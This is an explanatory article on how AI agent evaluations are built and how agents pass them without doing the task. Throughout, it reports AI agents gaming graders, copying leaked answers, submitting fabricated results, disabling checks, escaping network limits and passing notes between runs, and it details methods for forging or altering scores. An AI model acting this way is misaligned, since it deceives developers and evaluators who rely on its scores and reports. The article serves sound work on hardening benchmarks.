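# When Breaking an AI Agent's Test Environment Is Easier Than Solving the Test

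## How an agent evaluation works and how a score can be earned without the task

An agent evaluation tests what an AI model can do when it works with tools over many steps. The evaluator gives the model a computer to work on and a task, such as repairing a bug in a software library or breaking into a practice server. The model works in a loop, in which it calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses the next call. A model running this way is called an *agent*. When it stops, a program, another model or a person scores the work. Researchers use the scores to follow progress, companies use them to choose which model to deploy, and AI developers use them to decide what safeguards a new model needs.

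A score supports those decisions only if the agent earned it with the ability in question, and the tools that let an agent do the task also give it other ways to pass. An agent that can run code may be able to find the answer on the computer it is using, change the tests, or get off that computer. If one of these takes less skill or effort than the task, a high score may show nothing about the ability the evaluator cares about. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited runs of 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

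### One run, from task text to score

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a small example in detail. Reward hacking is the machine-learning term for getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent gets a 50-megabyte log from a software service and must write out the trace IDs (labels that identify individual requests) for entries that fall in a given time window and carry given error codes.

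The run begins with the *harness*, the software that starts the agent, passes it the task, runs its tool calls and collects its work. The harness generates the input files and a private specification for grading. It then sends the model a short prompt that lists the available tools (a command line, a Python interpreter and file access) and identifies the file containing the task and the folder for the results. The prompt does not mention scoring rules or monitoring. The model then works alone until it reports that it is finished or 15 minutes run out. This time limit is its *budget*, a term that also covers limits on tokens, money or attempts.

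The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment in which the agent is supposed to stay. Most of the harness runs outside it. *Sandboxing*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that in Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, the main evaluation process receives the tool call and passes the work, such as a shell command, into the sandbox. In Thaman's benchmark, the sandbox has no network access.

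When the agent stops, the *grader* scores its work. In this evaluation, the grader is a program outside the sandbox that reads a single output folder, recomputes the right answer from data the agent should not have seen, and returns pass or fail. The harness also records a *transcript* of the agent's actions, tool outputs and, where available, reasoning. Thaman runs a second program over the transcript to look for exploits and reports its findings separately, so one run can count as both correct and exploitative.

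Other evaluations use different kinds of graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders, and warns against trusting the agent's own report. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Where grading happens also varies, and this matters more than the type of grader. A grader usually has to run a piece of software to assess it, and many benchmarks run it on the machine the agent has just been working on. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verdict then rests on tests, tools, files and reports that the agent could have changed. The harness, sandbox, network rules and grader together make up the *environment*, and a weakness in any of them can let an agent pass without completing the task.

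### What counts as cheating

Two government institutes have published definitions, and they put the line in different places.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a difference between the task as built and what the evaluator wanted to measure, solving the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. The definition also applies whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that nobody wanted this solution, which NIST treats as an important but separate question.

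AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that serves as a shortcut or workaround to the goal. The definition suits AISI's cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent searches for a *flag*, a secret string that proves it broke into the target. These tasks require hacking, so someone has to specify what the agent may hack. AISI also counts failed attempts, whereas CAISI's definition refers to solving the task.

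A case from CAISI's own logs shows how the two could part. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real, already repaired bugs from open-source libraries. CAISI had allowed internet access during these runs so that agents could install the packages they needed. In two tasks OpenAI's o3 used that access to fetch a newer version of the library and read how its maintainers had fixed the bug, according to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*. By CAISI's definition this is plainly cheating, since a programmer facing an unsolved bug has no future version to copy from. By AISI's it depends on the task text. The network was open and installing packages was the reason for opening it. Unless the instructions put newer releases out of bounds, a reviewer going by the rules would struggle to name the one that o3 broke. (A reviewer who reads "scope" generously could still convict, because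 AISI's definition also mentions solutions that the task was not meant to permit.)

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating across ten kinds of work, takes a third approach. It judges an agent by the expectation of honest work that the assignment implies, even when nobody states it. For example, looking up an existing proof is fine if a user simply wants the theorem proved, but it is cheating in a job interview, even with the same files on the same machine. Phan, Yang and colleagues prefer implied expectations because an explicit ban turns the exercise into a test of instruction following and hints that someone is checking. They don't penalize an agent for stumbling on a clue, and count only what it does next.

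AISI's and CheatBench's approaches are better for judging a model's conduct, since it seems unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. They are less suited to judging a score, because the two SWE-bench passes overstate o3's skill at fixing bugs by the same amount whether or not the prompt forbade the lookup. Those passes also disadvantage any model that kept to the spirit of the task. So the useful distinction here is between the *intended route*, earning the score with the ability the evaluator wants to measure, and an *unintended route*, any other way to a passing score, forbidden or not.

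This depends on the evaluator knowing which ability they intended to test. In a hacking task, finding an easier way in than the designer planned might be an accident of the set-up, or it might be the skill under test. Designers also get their own criteria wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader failed it. Evaluators will have fewer such cases to dispute if they write down the intended ability before the runs start.

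### Leaked answers, fooled graders, crossed boundaries

CAISI sorts its cases into two groups, solution contamination and grader gaming. A third group should have its own name because it requires different skills and can cause damage outside the test.

*Answer leakage* means that the agent obtains the answer during the run instead of working it out. In one programming task that Houlamy and colleagues discuss, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace"; an agent that finds "ace" in the test files can simply write it in. (This differs from a model having seen the answer in training, before the run began.)

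*Grader gaming* means an agent changes the scoring or deceives the grader instead of doing the task. NIST reports that when OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, it switched off the check, and the tests passed.

A *boundary breach* means that the agent gets past the sandbox or its network limits. This nearly happened at AISI after it made a task unsolvable by setting it up wrongly. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

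One run can combine leakage, gaming and a breach, because leakage describes where the answer came from, gaming describes what happened to the scoring, and a breach describes where the agent went. A breach usually raises the score only if it gives the agent access to an answer or the grader, so breaches tend to occur alongside leakage or gaming. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI escaped their network restrictions and broke into another company's systems while looking for solutions. Leakage and gaming can also occur together, as when an agent reaches into the grader to get a leaked answer. Houlamy and colleagues cite a model, tested by the evaluation organisation METR, that extracted the correct answer from the scoring program after the program had computed it.

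This overlap affects any count of cheating by type. Thaman records which of six categories each run triggers, then assigns a primary category by a fixed order of precedence, with tampering first. A run that both read a leaked file and edited a test therefore has tampering as its primary category, and a different order would change the breakdown of the same runs.

### Eight tool calls or two

Thaman estimates that the intended route through the log-search task takes roughly eight tool calls. The agent parses the log, filters it by time and error code, removes duplicates and writes the list. One o3 run finished in two calls. It listed the task folder and noticed an index file that was part of the grader's metadata and was never mentioned in the task text. The file contained the trace IDs, already computed, and the agent copied them into its output.

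The output was correct, and the grader marked it correct. Only the record of which files the agent had read showed that it had cheated. When Thaman removed the metadata folder from the sandbox, the same agent solved the task honestly.

*Task hardness* is the skill and effort that the intended route takes for a given model and budget. *Environment hardness* is the skill and effort that the easiest unintended route takes for the same model and budget. In this example, the intended route took about eight tool calls and the shortcut took two. Tool calls are a rough unit because they measure effort but not skill. A call that lists a folder counts the same as one that runs a carefully written parser. That hardly matters here, because the shortcut also took less skill.

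Removing the folder raised environment hardness without changing the task. Thaman also made the tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits, but kept the same shortcuts, and exploit rates went up. Thaman's explanation is that exploits emerge when they are simpler than honest solutions "under the agent's effective search process". That qualification matters because a shortcut is only simpler for an agent that can find it and carry it out.

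The second run, in which o3 did the task honestly, also shows that a model that passes by an unintended route may still be able to do the task. o3 could do it all along, so the first score happened to be correct. But that score wasn't evidence of o3's ability, because a model worse at log analysis but equally good at noticing stray files would have received it too.

Task hardness and environment hardness both change with the model, and CAISI's logs give a hint of how. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, NIST found that only GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) solved challenges by finding published flags or walkthroughs online. The older and smaller models in the comparison never did. On another benchmark, the agent had to bring down a server by exploiting a particular known flaw, and even GPT-4o, a much weaker agent, passed by flooding the server with data instead.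 Almost any agent could have used this second shortcut, but the first may have been beyond the weaker models. The logs can't confirm that, because a model that never looked for a walkthrough may have been unable to find one or may just not have tried. The *exploit rate*, the share of runs in which an agent uses or tries an unintended route, is therefore evidence about environment hardness but not a direct measure of it.

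A stronger model will often find it easier both to solve the task and to break the test environment, but the two may not get easier at the same rate. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws but only slightly better at biology, a biology evaluation that was sound for the predecessor may no longer work for the new model, even though the evaluation itself hasn't changed.

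Time limits matter in a similar way. If the intended work takes 20 minutes and the limit is 15, the agent can't finish it, however capable it is, but it still has time for a shortcut that takes two tool calls. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to build a machine-learning model in five steps. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented performance figures, citing time constraints in its reasoning. More time would have made the intended work more feasible, but if the environment had hidden weaknesses, the agent would also have had more time to search for them.

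The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Evaluators often report pass@k, which measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ tries. If an unintended route works with probability $q$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is $1-(1-q)^k$. When $q$ is 2%, that chance is 2% for a single run and about 64% for 50 runs. Because a shortcut too unreliable to matter in one attempt can decide the result over 50, evaluators have to report the number of attempts behind any estimate of environment hardness.

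## Listing the routes to a passing score

An evaluator's first job is to list the routes to a passing score, because environment hardness depends on the easiest unintended one. An evaluator who judges every listed route correctly but misses one can overestimate the hardness but can't underestimate it.

An evaluator can list the routes by working backwards from the score and writing down everything that could change it: the tests, the programs the tests call, the files they read, the report the harness collects, the network, and the instructions to a judge model if there is one. For each item, the evaluator asks whether the agent can read, change or imitate it.

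Routes that begin a few steps back from the score are easy to miss. Houlamy and colleagues describe a case from Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work. The test set-up uses an ordinary download program to fetch the software that runs the tests, and the agent can replace that program while working on the task. The replacement then installs a test runner that reports success whatever the agent did. An evaluator who had protected only the test files would have missed this route.

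Evaluators can just as easily overlook imitation. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed without a working display by installing empty software packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing the command that lists the resolutions with one that printed the expected text. If the evaluator blocks one of these methods, the others still work.

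### Six classes of route

Houlamy and colleagues sort the documented attacks into six classes, and a single attack can belong to several. They draw on benchmark audits, studies of reward hacking, an incident report and older work on grading programming contests.

*Disclosed answers.* The agent obtains expected answers, hidden tests or the conditions for passing. A coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the fix from the software's own change history, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*

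An agent can *forge results* when the evaluator accepts a report of success without checking it. On SWE-bench, an agent's patch can include a settings file that the testing software loads automatically. That file can rewrite the reported outcome of every test, even though the tests themselves are correct.

*Altered checks.* The agent modifies the tests, the scoring code or the tools they rely on. A model that METR was testing replaced the scoring program with a stub that accepted every submission.

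In *interference between cases*, something left behind by one test changes the result of another. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The tests run it as Python first, then run the compiled C version on the same machine, so the Python code can replace the compiled program with one that just prints the answer.

The agent's code can produce *malicious output*, which exploits the software that reads it. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own graders reserved memory according to a number that the agent's program reported, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. A crash doesn't earn a passing score by itself, but it might if the harness handles errors badly. Wang and colleagues found that in MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, an error during grading produced a missing score, which the harness did not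 count as a failure.

*Misuse of permitted access.* The agent contacts a service that the task doesn't require, or uses a permitted service for an unintended purpose. OpenAI's agents had permission to use a package mirror, a local store of installable software. They used its shared login to build a message board and pass notes between runs. A list of allowed destinations could not have prevented this, because the mirror was on it.

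The class of disclosed answers corresponds to answer leakage, and the next four classes are mostly forms of grader gaming. Misusing permitted access can lead to answer leakage or a boundary breach.

The six classes leave out tests that accept bad work even when nobody has tampered with anything, but these belong on an evaluator's list too. Houlamy and colleagues treat such tests as the task author's responsibility, but found them in at least 34 of the 180 tasks they attacked. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so an attacking agent passed by writing every number below ten million.

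### What common frameworks leave open

Few evaluators write their own harness, so many of the routes come with the framework they choose. Houlamy and colleagues compare seven existing set-ups, all of which run the agent's code to grade it. The table lists the classes that five of them do not prevent.

| Set-up | Classes it does not prevent |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench harness | interference between cases, malicious output |
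| METR Task Standard | interference between cases, malicious output |
| SWE-Lancer | forged results, altered checks, interference between cases, malicious output |
| Harbor, with tests in the agent's own container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | forged results, altered checks, interference between cases, malicious output, misuse of permitted access |
| Harbor, with tests in a separate container (DeepSWE v1.1) | forged results, interference between cases |

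The other two set-ups are AISI's Inspect framework and Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker, an add-on its developers proposed in October 2026. Both give some protection against every class, but neither fully prevents forged results, interference or malicious output by design, so part of the protection depends on whoever writes the task. No framework in the comparison fully prevents misuse of permitted access.

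A framework can separate the agent from the grader less than it appears to. Inspect's scorers, for example, run outside the sandbox, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, which still contains any files, tools and processes the agent left there. The SWE-bench harness grades in a fresh container, but it applies the agent's patch there and then reads the verdict from a log that the patched code can write to.

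These ratings come from the makers of a competing framework, SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers away from any machine that runs the agent's code. Only they credit SplitBench with preventing forged results, interference and malicious output. They also tested the original graders of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, by telling a model to pass without solving the task. Of 96 completed attempts, 71 succeeded. The model's safeguards intervened in another 264 attempts, so the success rate might not hold for the benchmarks as a whole, but the successes show that the open classes aren't just theoretical.

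### Programs that pass without solving anything

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100%, or nearly, on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general-purpose assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use). The team blamed poor isolation between agents and graders more than individual bugs in the scoring code.

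In May the same group, Wang and colleagues, published BenchJack, a tool that automates such audits. They first reviewed known cases of reward hacking by hand and traced them to eight recurring flaws:

- Isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solution. NetArena, a benchmark of network management, has 5,000 questions with their answers in its public code repository.
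- Code execution in the grader: the grader runs text supplied by the agent as if it were part of the program.
- Judge injection: the harness pastes the agent's answer into a judge model's prompt without marking it off, so the answer can include instructions to the judge.
- Weak string matching: the grader looks for a word or number anywhere in the answer. In WebArena, which tests web browsing, one long fixed answer can pass many different tasks.
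- Logic gaps: the grader checks less than the task demands.
- Trust in untrusted output: the grader relies on a file or log that the agent could have written. In FrontierSWE, a set of coding tasks with a 20-hour horizon, the agent can write the file from which the harness takes the final score.
- Excessive permissions: the agent has powers that the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights or unrestricted internet access.

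BenchJack then directs a coding agent, Claude Code in the published experiments, through three stages. The coding agent first maps the benchmark, including every place where the tested agent's output enters the grading. It then checks for the eight flaws and records each instance's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. To keep the test fair, the program has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model during an evaluation.

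Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, with these results:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tasks passed by the exploit | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | software bugs | 500 of 500 | trust in untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | software engineering | 731 of 731 | isolation failure, trust in untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | long coding projects | 17 of 17 | isolation failure, trust in untrusted output |
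| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | all | isolation failure |
| OSWorld | desktop use | 369 of 369 | trust in untrusted output |
| WebArena | web browsing | 812 of 812 | answers shipped with the test, weak string matching |
| NetArena | network management | 5,000 of 5,030 | code execution in the grader |
| MLE-bench | machine learning | 74 of 75 | answers shipped with the test, logic gaps |
| SkillsBench | coding skills | 79 of 88 | isolation failure |
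| AgentBench | mixed | 300 of 903 | code execution in the grader |

They describe nine of the ten results as near-perfect. On SkillsBench, the nine misses came from containers that failed to load, so the exploit itself may have worked on every task it reached. AgentBench is the exception because it combines several kinds of task with different graders. The exploit passed all 300 of its database tasks and none of the others. (For Terminal-Bench, the paper lists 89 tasks in its overview but reports 241 passes out of 241 in its detailed results.)

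BenchJack recorded 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks, but the total is a poor measure of environment hardness. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw in a shared grader can raise the overall score to 100%, while dozens of single-task flaws may barely change it. An evaluator should therefore note how many tasks each route covers and start with the routes that cover every task.

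OSWorld's result rose from 73% in April to 100% in May. An audit can prove that a route exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. An audit therefore gives an upper bound on environment hardness, which a better search can lower.

The programs behind these scores can't solve problems, so all of their points come from weaknesses in the environment. If such a program scores 100%, environment hardness is about as low as it can be, because every task has an unintended route that takes no more skill than running a prepared script. Making the tasks more difficult wouldn't help, because the script would still pass them. A strong model and a weak one would also get the same score if both used the script.

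Finding a route can still take much more skill than using it. BenchJack could read the benchmark's source code, while an agent in an ordinary run might see only the task and its working files. Zhong and colleagues give an example of how much this matters from KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors and the grader compares its speed with that of a reference program. On one task, attacking agents with access to the grader's code succeeded twice by slowing down the reference program. None of 49 attempts without that access used this trick. But once someone finds a route and publishes it, later models may learn about it in training or look it up during a run.

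An agent can pass some benchmark tasks by doing nothing. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, reports that a do-nothing agent outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk to users and operate tools. As an easy check for this problem, Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that returns empty answers on every task and investigating any task where it scores above zero.

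### Whether models use the open routes

Even if these results are all correct, they may not matter for real scores, because BenchJack was trying to cheat. A model that is trying to do its task may never find an open route, or may find one and not use it.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of a task in which the agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. In one run, the agent built a program to match the records. In another, it downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and converted them to the required format. Both runs received full marks. An evaluator therefore needs separate records of whether a task has an open route and whether a particular run used it.

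The distinction is easier to see with a simple model. Suppose an agent can solve a share $a$ of the tasks by the intended route, a share $r$ of tasks has an open unintended route, and the agent takes that route with probability $u$ when it can't solve the task. If open routes are equally common among easy and hard tasks, the expected score is

$$s = a + (1-a)\,r\,u.$$

BenchJack's programs have $a=0$ and $u=1$, so their score is $r$. For a real agent, a high $r$ does no harm as long as $u$ is zero. Suppose $r$ is 1 and the agent can solve 30% of the tasks. If it takes the open route on 5% of the remaining tasks, it scores 33.5%. A successor that can solve the same 30% but takes the route on half of the remaining tasks scores 65%.

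Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to pass tasks without solving them, but didn't let them see the grader's code. The models succeeded on 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. A judge model separated the hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack. So models with an incentive to cheat but limited information can exploit far fewer tasks than BenchJack could.

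The exact share of hackable tasks is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues count 13 among the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) counts 47 of the same 89, and 409 of 1,860 tasks overall (22%). Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful hacks, so they probably rest on the same attacks. Some tasks appear in more than one benchmark, and the gap may come from how each paper counted them.

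CAISI's historical logs show what models did when nobody had told them to cheat. Hamin and Edelman report the share of runs in which a model passed by cheating:

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of runs, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gaming the tests | 0.2% |
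| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The figures in the table are lower bounds because the AI tool CAISI used to search the logs may have missed some successes. People confirmed every success in the table.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely between models and tasks. The SWE-bench figures cover five models, each run once on 498 tasks. According to NIST, all five cases of gaming the tests came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1%, five times the average. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the rate depended heavily on which tasks were in the set.

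Low success rates also do not mean that the models rarely tried. NIST says that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. Models also edited SWE-bench's test files, o4-mini most often, but those edits had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading.

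Other evaluations have found much higher rates. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Buntz notes that the rate reached 100% on the tasks where the model could see the scoring function. Kouremetis's audit of hacking tasks found an average gap of about 15 percentage points between passing and solving honestly. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 69% of the runs they labelled by hand, but this isn't a general rate, because they selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which the cheating was deliberately elicited.

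An audit like BenchJack's does not show that any particular model's score is false, as the objection says, but that is little reason for evaluators to leave a route open. A low rate of cheating today may mean that a model holds back or that it hasn't noticed the route, and either can change with the next model. CAISI's logs are already at least a year old. Closing a route also stops new models from using it, unless they find a way around the fix.

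### Cheating by the model and by the submitter

Like the agent, the company or researcher who submits a score to a public leaderboard can take shortcuts, because they often supply the software around the model. That software can set the time limit, add files to the sandbox and write the model's instructions. Each of these affects the score, so each belongs on the evaluator's list, marked as something the submitter can change.

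Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole and "cheating" for a submitter who alters the benchmark to help the agent or gives the agent information about specific tasks. (CAISI instead uses "cheating" for the model's conduct.) Terminal-Bench gives a reward-hacked run a score of zero, but takes down the whole submission if the submitter cheated.

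The update gives several examples. OpenBlock changed the time limits in its first submission for an agent called OB-1, and says it didn't know this was against the rules. It later stored encrypted solutions inside the agent's program, and has apologised for doing so. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the test files for each task during set-up, which the company says was an accident.

A score from OB-1's stored solutions is no evidence of whether the underlying model would cheat. It is also little evidence of environment hardness, because the submitter supplied the answers and the model didn't have to find them. Evaluators can rule out this kind of help by running the model in their own harness, but the model may still find shortcuts there.

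Responsibility is less clear for ForgeCode, whose agent starts each run by writing a file of instructions for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs to zero and left the submission up, which amounts to treating them as reward hacking. That seems reasonable if the model looked for the solution unprompted, but if it was following instructions in ForgeCode's software, the submitter would be at fault. Someone would have to read those instructions as well as the transcript to find out.

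BenchJack's perfect score of 812 on WebArena may also overstate what an agent could achieve without help from the person running the test. On the tasks that WebArena uses a language model to judge, the program standing in for the agent's model also answered the requests meant for the judge, and marked the answers correct. A model under test could do that only if the evaluator had set it up to judge its own work. On the 335 tasks that WebArena scores purely by matching text, the exploit needed only the agent's browser, which could open the local files containing the reference answers.

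## Estimating how hard the task is and finding tasks that cannot be solved

After listing the unintended routes, an evaluator needs to estimate how hard the task is in order to compare them with it. Researchers use four measures: the time a skilled person needs, the success rate at a fixed budget, the budget needed for a given success rate, and the number of tool calls in successful runs that used the intended route. All four assume that the intended route works, which isn't true for some tasks.

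### What each measure misses

An evaluator can estimate how long a task would take a person before any model has tried it. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* for SandboxEscapeBench, 18 tasks in which an agent has to break out of a container, a common kind of sandbox. One expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional who knows such escapes, and two other experts' ratings largely agreed.

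But people and models find different things hard. A note by a METR researcher on the limits of such estimates (METR, 2026) reports that the tasks models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, measured by how long they take people, partly because models perceive screens poorly. The note also mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price should track the hours a job takes.

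A model's success rate on a task measures how hard the task is for that model. Marchand and colleagues first ran each model five times on each task, with 2.5 million tokens per run. Five runs give only a rough estimate, because a model with a 20% chance of success per run fails all five about a third of the time. Raw success rates also include undeserved passes, like those in Kouremetis's audit, so they can make tasks look easier than they are.

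Evaluators can instead set a target success rate and estimate the budget needed to reach it. On SandboxEscapeBench, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The budget needed depends on the harness as well as the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks and ran the same models in several harnesses. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 96.0% of the tasks in one harness and 97.5% in another, but used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the first and 2.6 million in the second. The median failed run also wrote 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so an average over successful runs alone underestimates the tokens a task requires.

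Counts of tool calls have the same bias because they come only from successful runs, but they are still useful for comparing versions of one task. In Thaman's benchmark, the median successful honest run took 12 calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder variants, which gives some idea of how much honest work the changes added.

Honest successes can't be used to estimate a task's difficulty if there were none. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) sorts the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench by how long models took to solve them legitimately. It classes 40 tasks as easy (up to five minutes), 27 as medium (up to fifteen minutes), and 22 as hard, which includes any task that no model solved. This convention is reasonable for a chart, but it would group an impossible task with tasks that are only difficult.

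### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combines human completion times and model success rates into a single figure for each model, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time.

To estimate how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the estimate is $\sqrt{1\times 4}=2$ hours, compared with 2.5 hours for an ordinary average. A third person who gave up after ten hours would not change the estimate, because METR excludes failed attempts. This makes some tasks look shorter than they are, although people often fail for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty.

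METR then runs the agent on every task and fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the fit gives $h=2$ hours and $\beta=1$. The curve then predicts success on 88% of half-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is about 46 minutes. All of these times are how long the tasks take people, and the agent usually takes much less time.

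The curve is a weak guide to whether a model can solve a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who assumed even odds on one of these tasks would be badly wrong about two times in three.

The horizons are also uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Cheating also raises the estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's reviewers rejected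 at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Measures of a task's difficulty mean little if agents can pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for preventing this, which form the core of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

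*Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability. The "only if" fails when a shortcut lets an agent pass without the ability. For example, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of TAU-bench's airline tasks because agents should refuse some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The "if" fails when an agent has the ability but still can't finish, as happened when some of WebArena's practice websites limited how often agents could make requests.

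*Outcome validity* means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task. SWE-bench Verified does not fully meet this standard because a wrong patch can pass its tests. Zhu and colleagues cite work that found 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect as a result. They also checked ten popular benchmarks themselves and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven.

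The audits in the previous section were mostly searches for unintended routes, each of which breaks one of these conditions. Those audits would not reveal that a task is impossible for an able and honest agent, because a program written to cheat can still pass it, so evaluators need a separate check for impossible tasks.

### Checking that a task has a solution

Evaluators usually start by submitting a *reference solution*, which they know to be correct, to the grader. For each task, Marchand and colleagues wrote a script that exploits the intended weakness and retrieves the flag. They then gave the script to a model and had it run the evaluation, which also tested the harness. Dan and colleagues also submit an empty patch, which should fail every task.

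A reference solution proves that the tests can be passed, but an agent must also be able to work out a passing solution from the instructions. One task in SWE-Bench Pro asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, the instructions said to use the name of its folder. Agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending, which the instructions never mentioned. The reference solution passed, but every agent failed until the repaired instructions stated this rule.

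Expert review can catch this kind of fault. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing SWE-Bench Pro, using flags from AI audits. In all, the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though many of the repairs were to the grading software, not the task itself. In 141 tasks, the main fault was a test that required something the instructions didn't state. After an engineer edited a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

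Running several models on the tasks reveals faults that reviewers miss. Dan and colleagues ran two strong models, each in two harnesses, and a judge model read every failed run to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which had passed the earlier comparison of instructions, tests and reference solutions. Some faults only show up when a capable agent writes a sensible solution and the tests reject it. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking at outliers, because an easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and difficult tasks may contain a shortcut if they are the only ones agents solve.

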